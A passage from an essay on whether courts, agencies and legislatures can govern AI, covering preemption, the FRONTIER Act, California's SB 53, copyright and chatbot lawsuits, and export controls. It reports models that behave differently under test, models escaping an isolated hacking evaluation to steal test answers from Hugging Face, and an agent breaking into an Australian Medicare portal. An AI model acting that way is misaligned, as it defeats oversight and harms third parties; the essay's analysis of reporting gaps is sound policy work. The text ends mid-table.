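The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without a new law. Comparing countries helps a little, as it did with FTX's customers in Japan, but countries differ in many other ways. Companies with influence are also more likely to get a new law quickly, and once they have it, nobody can find out whether the old one would have worked. Congress stepped in on radio, reactor liability and online services before the older law had been given a real chance, and in all three cases an industry wanted protection. Some of these companies' claims may therefore have gone untested when a test would have shown they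 were false.

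## What is claimed about AI, and is AI different from the earlier cases?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had no comparable AI law to replace them. Supporters argued that fifty state legislatures were the wrong bodies to govern a national industry. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, but people soon made the argument again, and also claimed that courts, federal agencies and individual countries cannot govern AI. They give the same five reasons that people gave for earlier technologies.

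### Does AI change too fast for the law?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives figures for the argument from speed. Ball, a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, is mainly concerned with *frontier* AI, the most capable models at any given time. He says the efficiency of AI methods improves by about 400% a year, and expects an expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. A 400% improvement would cut the cost to a fifth, so the price of computing would also have to halve to reach a tenth. But even if the cost fell only to a fifth each year, a capability that cost $100 million would cost $4 million two years later. A law that applied to a handful of rich companies when legislators drafted it could soon apply to hundreds of small ones.

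Legal definitions go out of date too. Governments have often defined advanced models by the number of calculations used to train them. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and Ball says many of these definitions would not have covered the resulting models. He would regulate the companies instead of individual models.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, does some of both. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives more duties to developers with larger revenues and AI budgets. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most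 of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations. The definition would miss those models, although the bill would still cover a company that had trained even one model above the threshold. The bill lets a federal official raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Ball's worry about definitions is therefore justified, but Congress could fix this one by letting the official lower the threshold too.

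Opponents of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, also point to how fast AI is advancing. In June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, warned Congress that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI advanced quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. If lawmakers usually act too late, preventing some of them from acting seems unlikely to help.

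Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions have more time than this debate assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades redesigning them. Getting people to reorganise their work around a new product is a separate step from inventing the method or building the product, and it is slow. Hospitals and banks are especially cautious because their mistakes can have serious consequences and existing rules already apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to strengthen existing regulators and defences. For example, a model asked to write an e-mail often lacks the information to identify a fraudster, but the recipient's e-mail filter may have better evidence.

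Their argument is persuasive about uses that depend on a cautious organisation, such as a hospital that must first redesign its wards, but much less so about misuse, because a hacker does not have to wait for such changes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in AI policy after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. Trump administration officials who had dismissed cyber risks for months began to take them seriously.

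The closest earlier case is the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for the internet. Regulators were weak afterward partly because Congress chose not to give them more powers. The same choice can do more harm when technology develops faster.

### Who answers for what a model's users do?

Ball also argues that ordinary liability law does not fit companies that sell intelligence. Under that law, a business is normally negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. Ball imagines a world in which people have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. He thinks the person selling the water should not be liable for everything anyone does with it, and notes that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster made a call.

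The comparison is incomplete because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for suspicious use, whereas the spring's owner cannot make the water stop working for a murderer. Ball includes both refusals and monitoring among the safeguards he wants. An AI developer is therefore more like Napster, which could remove songs from its index, than like a telephone company. Negligence law would make the developer pay only for harm it carelessly failed to prevent, not for every foreseeable harm.

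Ball's practical objections are stronger. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so courts produce few precedents, and only about half of the money paid in American injury cases reaches the victims. In the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, about 85% does. Ball also fears that one bad ruling by an inexpert jury could delay American companies in a race with China, though this is an argument about what courts should risk rather than what they can do.

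Ball would protect AI developers from injury claims over customers' misuse if the developers accepted private regulation. The closest earlier case is Section 230, which left courts with few chances to decide what a careful company should do. Ball's protection would be harder to get because developers would first have to meet safety standards, and it would not cover reckless developers.

For many other AI problems, the mismatch with existing law is narrower. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites maritime law that defines a ship as a "manned" vessel and traffic laws against leaving a car unattended. Legislatures must amend such laws before ships and cars can operate themselves, but Chesterman does not think AI requires a complete overhaul of regulation.

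### Would private regulators know more?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that legislatures and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. They proposed a market in regulation, in which a government would set the goals and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of supervision, perhaps using AI themselves.

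In Ball's voluntary version, a developer would choose a licensed regulator, meet its standards and accept an annual audit in exchange for protection from lawsuits. He thinks government would do this work badly because agencies adopt new technology slowly, companies may not trust them with commercial secrets, and Congress underfunds them. He cites the office that enforces chip export controls, which Congress underfunded even though both parties supported the controls. But Congress can choose to fund agencies better. Ball accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able experts, so he does not treat recruitment as a problem unique to government.

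Private regulators have a conflict of interest, because they need to attract the companies they supervise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the rating agencies that judged their mortgage securities to be safe. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that a negligent regulator lose its licence and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. If one laboratory caused a disaster, others using the same lax regulator would lose their protection too, so careful laboratories should avoid lax regulators. But the threat becomes less believable as a regulator gets bigger, because a government might hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, much as the US government hesitated to let AIG fail.

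The FRONTIER Act would make part of this idea compulsory. Developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. Federal auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which matters because an employee may know of violations that a verifier has missed.

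AI companies know more about the technology than the public does. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from 20% two decades ago. But regulators have long relied on companies for information. The 1938 drug law dealt with this problem by requiring companies to prove their drugs were safe before selling them.

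Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, identifies a problem that such a law may not solve. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its workings are secret, but a statistician could check them if a court forced its developer to disclose them. Recent frontier models, by contrast, can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost argues that even full access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it works) and training records does not solve this problem.

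Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen installed software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers discovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Inspectors could likewise study how AI models behave in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately and could explain it, whereas an AI developer may not know why its model behaves differently under test. This gives some support to the claim that AI is different. Rost's evidence that oversight weakens as models become more capable is weaker. He rated six oversight arrangements himself, and the most capable models happened to be under voluntary commitments, which are weak whatever they cover.

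### Are fifty state legislatures the wrong bodies?

After the Senate's vote, Republicans tried again in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons for curbing state laws:

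- Fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups.
- Some laws may force models to give false results. The order's example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.
- Some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

The complaint about Colorado is about one legislature's choices, while the other two are claims that states are unsuited to governing AI. Johnson and Post made much the same argument about the internet in 1996, when they warned that every website would have to obey every country's law.

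The order set up a team of government lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. It did not repeal any state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to repeal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that Congress had not passed a preemption statute. Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a statement that state AI laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation, a position Butler's group also disputes. States had meanwhile passed more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried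 to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the moratorium. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, but they could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress since the House sent the bill to committees in July. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive.

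*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill could face a presidential veto.

Complying with fifty different laws costs more than complying with one, but for frontier developers the burden looks smaller than the order suggests. Trahan's office describes the main state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as "closely related". New York's most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so they should not affect a start-up. Laws on how businesses use AI vary more and may affect smaller firms. None of this shows that state legislatures cannot write workable rules. If Congress overrides the frontier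 laws before they have had time to work, nobody will learn whether the states could have governed AI, just as nobody learned whether courts could have managed radio.

### Does AI need its own atomic energy agency?

A country faces the border problem on a larger scale, because a dangerous model developed abroad could harm its citizens however well it regulates companies at home. Several writers therefore look to nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive the 1946 idea of international control. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and limit the computing hardware supplied to countries that did not join.

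Critics reply that AI is useful throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies rather than governments develop most AI. The first objection also applied partly to nuclear technology, since reactors and bombs shared materials and skills. But very few businesses need enriched uranium, whereas nearly every country wants advanced chips for ordinary purposes. An inspector who found a data centre would still have to learn what software it was running.

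Boudreaux and colleagues object on political grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Governments do not yet share such an understanding about AI. Jeffrey Ding adds that countries need considerable trust to help each other with complex safety technology, because the exchange may expose secrets. Stalin faced the same problem with inspection, which could also have exposed secrets.

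International cooperation on AI has been poor so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. At a UN summit that year, governments showed no interest in creating an ambitious new body or funding one. Chesterman argues that major international institutions usually follow a crisis, although the treaty to protect the ozone layer shows that governments can sometimes act quickly. Most of this is evidence that states are unwilling, rather than unable, to act together.

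### Can anyone afford to learn by trial and error?

Some people building frontier AI say a mistake could be too serious to correct. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

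Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Kaplan offered Anthropic's cooperation but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and could make it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

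The closest precedent for an agreement among AI companies to limit their work is the scientists' pause in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. AI companies have much more money at stake than those scientists did, and one that broke the agreement could gain customers. Ball warns that competition law may make companies reluctant even to share safety information directly, so they might need a government's help to agree on limits. In Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, which the nuclear review describes, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and better safety measures can sometimes increase risk by encouraging earlier release.

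On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

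The suit assumes that a court using general-purpose law can deal with the greatest risk anyone attributes to AI. An order could affect these companies, which have offices and assets within the court's reach. But it would not bind their competitors in China, and the judge would have to define which models were too advanced and decide when work could resume. Those decisions affect one another, so the judge would face another polycentric problem, like assigning radio channels.

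Congress could give an agency a better tool for this purpose. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, subject to court review. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. Governments have long had the power to stop a product before it harms anyone, but it is hard to recognise the danger in time. No earlier case shows that an agency could do that with a technology its own makers do not fully understand.

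### What if the system acts on its own?

In a July 2026 statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin supported the FRONTIER Act by saying that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's "testing environment" and reached other systems. Tornado Cash's contracts also ran without human direction, but they carried out the same few operations every time, while an AI agent can choose steps that nobody specified.

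The law can still hold someone responsible. Even Ball, who wants to limit developers' liability, would let victims sue a company whose model escaped during internal testing and defrauded them. Chesterman wants rules that make every AI system traceable to a person, company or state.

Autonomy does make AI different from the earlier cases, but for now it is a much bigger obstacle to preventing harm than to deciding who should pay for it. The threat of damages can influence the company, but the company may not know how its model will behave, and this is harder to find out if the model can recognise tests. If a copy of the model escaped to computers that the company did not control, a court could order the company to stop it, but the company might be unable to obey.

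### What can a government get hold of?

Training a frontier model is easier to supervise than the early internet was, because only a few companies can afford the chips and data centres. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, other people can download and run it, and governments face much the same problem as they did with PGP and Gnutella.

| | The internet in 1996 | Training a frontier model | Running a downloaded model |
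|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Millions of people | A few companies | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What they need | A computer and a telephone line | Large data centres with scarce chips | From a good home computer to a rack of servers |
| Whom the law can act on | Internet providers, banks, local users | Developers, data centres, chip makers | Mainly the user |

Ball says the most advanced AI chips are among the most difficult goods ever made. He thinks American export controls worked reasonably well at first, but smugglers got around them and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. Within about two years, a policy meant to cover a few products had grown into a proposal to regulate large data centres around the world. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies,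 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ball expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually, which would end the American advantage.

Some proposals would detect misuse with a monitor built into each chip, which could check what the chip was computing, including when someone ran a downloaded model. Ball objects that this would create a security weakness in every machine and perhaps let governments spy on users. The closest earlier case is the Clipper chip, which failed because buyers had alternatives.

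Releasing a model's weights for download weakens most of the other controls. The developer cannot recall the model or monitor how strangers use it on their own computers, and those users can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Officials recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir in 1937, but no agency could collect every copy of a file. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risk, but he accepted that this could change.

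Controls on frontier developers may therefore only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. If Chinese laboratories really are about 90 days behind and publish the weights of their best models, such a capability might stay within a few American companies for only that long. That may be enough time to fix a serious flaw in widely used software, but not to replace the world's ciphers.

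## How have existing institutions handled AI so far?

Institutions have so far taken between three months and more than six years to respond to problems with AI. If the leading American laboratories are only a few months ahead of their competitors, a legal response that takes years may come too late. The intervals in the table are only roughly comparable, because some start with a harmful event and others with a lawsuit or a proposed law.

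| Who responded | Start | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian agency | June 2026: an AI agent breaches a Medicare portal | September 2026: staff confirm the flaw | 88 days, 5 of them after OpenAI's warning |
| New York federal court | March 2023: lawyers cite cases that ChatGPT had invented | June 2023: the judge fines them | Under 4 months |
| European Union | January 2026: outcry over sexualised AI images of real people | December 2026: a ban on "nudification" apps applies | 11 months |
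| California legislature | January 2025: a senator introduces SB 53 | January 2026: the law takes effect | 12 months |
| Florida federal court | February 2024: a boy dies after long use of a chatbot | May 2025: the judge lets his mother's lawsuit proceed | 15 months |
| California federal court | August 2024: authors sue Anthropic | July 2026: the court approves a $1.5 billion settlement | 23 months |
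| Federal Trade Commission | July 2020: Reuters reports on Rite Aid's facial recognition | December 2023: the agency bars the company from using it | 3 years 5 months |
| US Commerce Department | October 2022: chip export controls leave remote use open | November 2026: a new rule covers it | 4 years 1 month |
| European Union | April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act | August 2026: it can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
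| Philadelphia appeals court | May 2020: Thomson Reuters sues ROSS | September 2026: the court rules | 6 years 4 months |

### Copyright in the courts

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions whose editors write headnotes summarising the points of law in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each of which paired a legal question with passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions.

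American copyright law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier had a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. In Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the question of fair use to a jury in 2023. He revised that decision in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains. He found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

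The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did, had advertised itself as a competitor, and had won over some law firms. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

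The judges decided the case without a new statute, which is evidence against the claim that old legal categories cannot cover AI. The case also shows how slow courts can be. ROSS closed in early 2021, saying it could not afford the lawsuit, and the appeal ruling came more than five years later. The biggest question still open is how the ruling applies to generative models, which produce new text, whereas ROSS's program only returned existing passages. Lawyers expect parties in the pending generative AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

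Trial judges have disagreed about training generative models on copyrighted books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books without the authors' permission, but could not keep a permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies. Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals.

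Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 works. The statute lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a trial could have cost the company from $360 million to $72 billion. General-purpose law therefore made an AI company pay a large sum within two years. But Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books, and the settlement set no precedent on training. The combined lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft, the first filed in 2023, were still pending in November 2026.

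### Who is responsible for what a chatbot says?

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in November 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for careless misinformation, as it would have for a mistake anywhere else on the airline's website.

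Lawsuits over deaths are harder, because the plaintiff must show that the chatbot's design helped cause the death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product whose maker can be liable for defective design, and said she was not yet prepared to hold that its output was speech.

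Conway's reasoning, like the later Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, concerned design. But Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other parents have sued OpenAI, beginning with those of 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and said Raine had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms.

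The California legislature passed a law before the courts had finished. Since January 2026, the law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and has let injured users sue. It took effect 22 months after Setzer's death, about as long as Garcia's case took to settle.

### Old powers, new targets

The Federal Trade Commission can act against AI companies without an AI statute, under a 1938 law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000 and had to notify past customers. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and false matches led its staff to follow and accuse innocent people. In December 2023 the commission barred Rite Aid from using the technology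 for five years, though the chain had already stopped in 2020.

How the commission uses these powers depends on who runs it. In 2024 it banned Rytr, a small AI company, from selling a tool that wrote detailed customer reviews from very little user input. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, calling it legally unjustified and a burden on innovation. The statute hadn't changed in between, just as securities law hadn't changed when the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase.

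From October 2022, the Commerce Department's export controls restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The department had long treated letting a foreigner use a computer remotely as a service, not an export. The rule of November 2026 avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips themselves.

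Once the department had decided what to do, it moved quickly by issuing an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Most of the four years therefore went on deciding whether to act, and how. The rule may be important. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who predicted that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost all access. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

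### What do the new state laws require?

While Congress argued about whether to override state AI laws, three states passed laws on frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

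In California, AI companies write their own safety rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. The state does not set how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" behind this choice, much like Collingridge's. California has responded by collecting evidence before writing stricter rules.

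The public will see little of that evidence. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may remove what they consider trade secrets. The state will publish its first summary in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires safety frameworks from developers above the $500 million line, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day and will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to do so. Only California's law was in force in 2026, so it is the only one that has begun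 to be tested in practice.

### Early and late in Europe

The European Commission proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

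These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but the technical standards explaining how companies could comply were not ready. Lawmakers therefore postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). This is the pacing problem in reverse, since the law came first and the institutions that had to fill in its details fell behind its timetable.

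The same amendment shows that European lawmakers can also act quickly. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, caused an outcry by producing sexualised pictures of real women and children. Lawmakers added a ban on apps made for this purpose to the amendment, and the ban has applied since 2 December. A narrow ban on something almost everyone condemns is much easier to agree on than standards for every hiring program in Europe.

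### Is the definition of a frontier model out of date?

California's SB 53 is a good test of the pacing problem because it sets a numerical threshold that technology can overtake. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. New York adopted the same threshold when it amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois, which borrowed much of California's wording, appears to have done so too. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

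Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the count included later training, according to a discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The count therefore seems to match the definition in California's SB 53, which would put most of the new models from a leading laboratory outside the law eleven months after it took effect.

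Better training methods are the main reason. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that these methods improve about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing. If a capability required 10²⁶ operations when Wiener introduced his bill, it required about 1.7 × 10²⁵ when the law took effect a year later. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months.

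The consequences depend on whether a company has trained any model above the line:

- If it has trained at least one, it counts as a frontier developer. It must have a framework and report incidents, but only for its frontier models. It can release a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model.
- If it has trained none, the law does not cover it at all, however capable its models are.

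Anthropic is probably in the first group. One participant in that discussion pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out the company's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The gap is more serious for a company that reaches the frontier later and with less compute, because it might never exceed the threshold.

California's legislature expected the compute threshold in SB 53 to become outdated, so the law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature must pass an amendment to adopt them, and the original bill took nearly nine months to pass. The EU gave the Commission more power. It can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities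 justify it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that the threshold would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that the lower threshold could impose costs on small developers and so help rich laboratories.

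Sacks's objection would be strong if computing were the only test, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that also have $500 million in revenue, which would still exempt most small companies. His argument relied partly on an estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some use less than a tenth of that.

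A lower threshold would also become outdated. If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, cutting the threshold to 10²⁵ would delay that by about 15 months. Switching to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, wouldn't solve the problem either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

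The number in SB 53 went out of date within a year, so the pacing problem is real in that case. The claim that legislatures cannot keep pace is much weaker, because the EU wrote a law that its executive can update, and California could do the same. It is not yet known whether California will act on its first set of recommendations.

### The hack that nobody had to report

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving a serious incident outside the law. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

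The larger obstacle seems to have been the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the hack arguably met the first two conditions but probably not the third. They object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident shows greater risk until after an investigation, which reporting is supposed to start.

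At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack had not met the threshold for a report. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws probably would not have required a report either. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

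Wiener believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the hack. The governor vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress had called the risks behind it "hypothetical". The veto is good evidence that the government was unwilling to act. But SB 1047 also required reports only for incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument under it. The bill's compulsory audits might have helped more. Independent researchers examined the incident, but only on terms the company set. They looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded.

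Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency rulemaking power, so that it can change what companies must report as new kinds of incident appear. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a little of this power. For example, the office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict (Counsel Stack), but it cannot add a fifth category of incident.

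### Eighty-three days without a warning

On 19 June 2026, another of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. It took public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

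Documents later tabled in parliament show where the time went. In Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the main dates are:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
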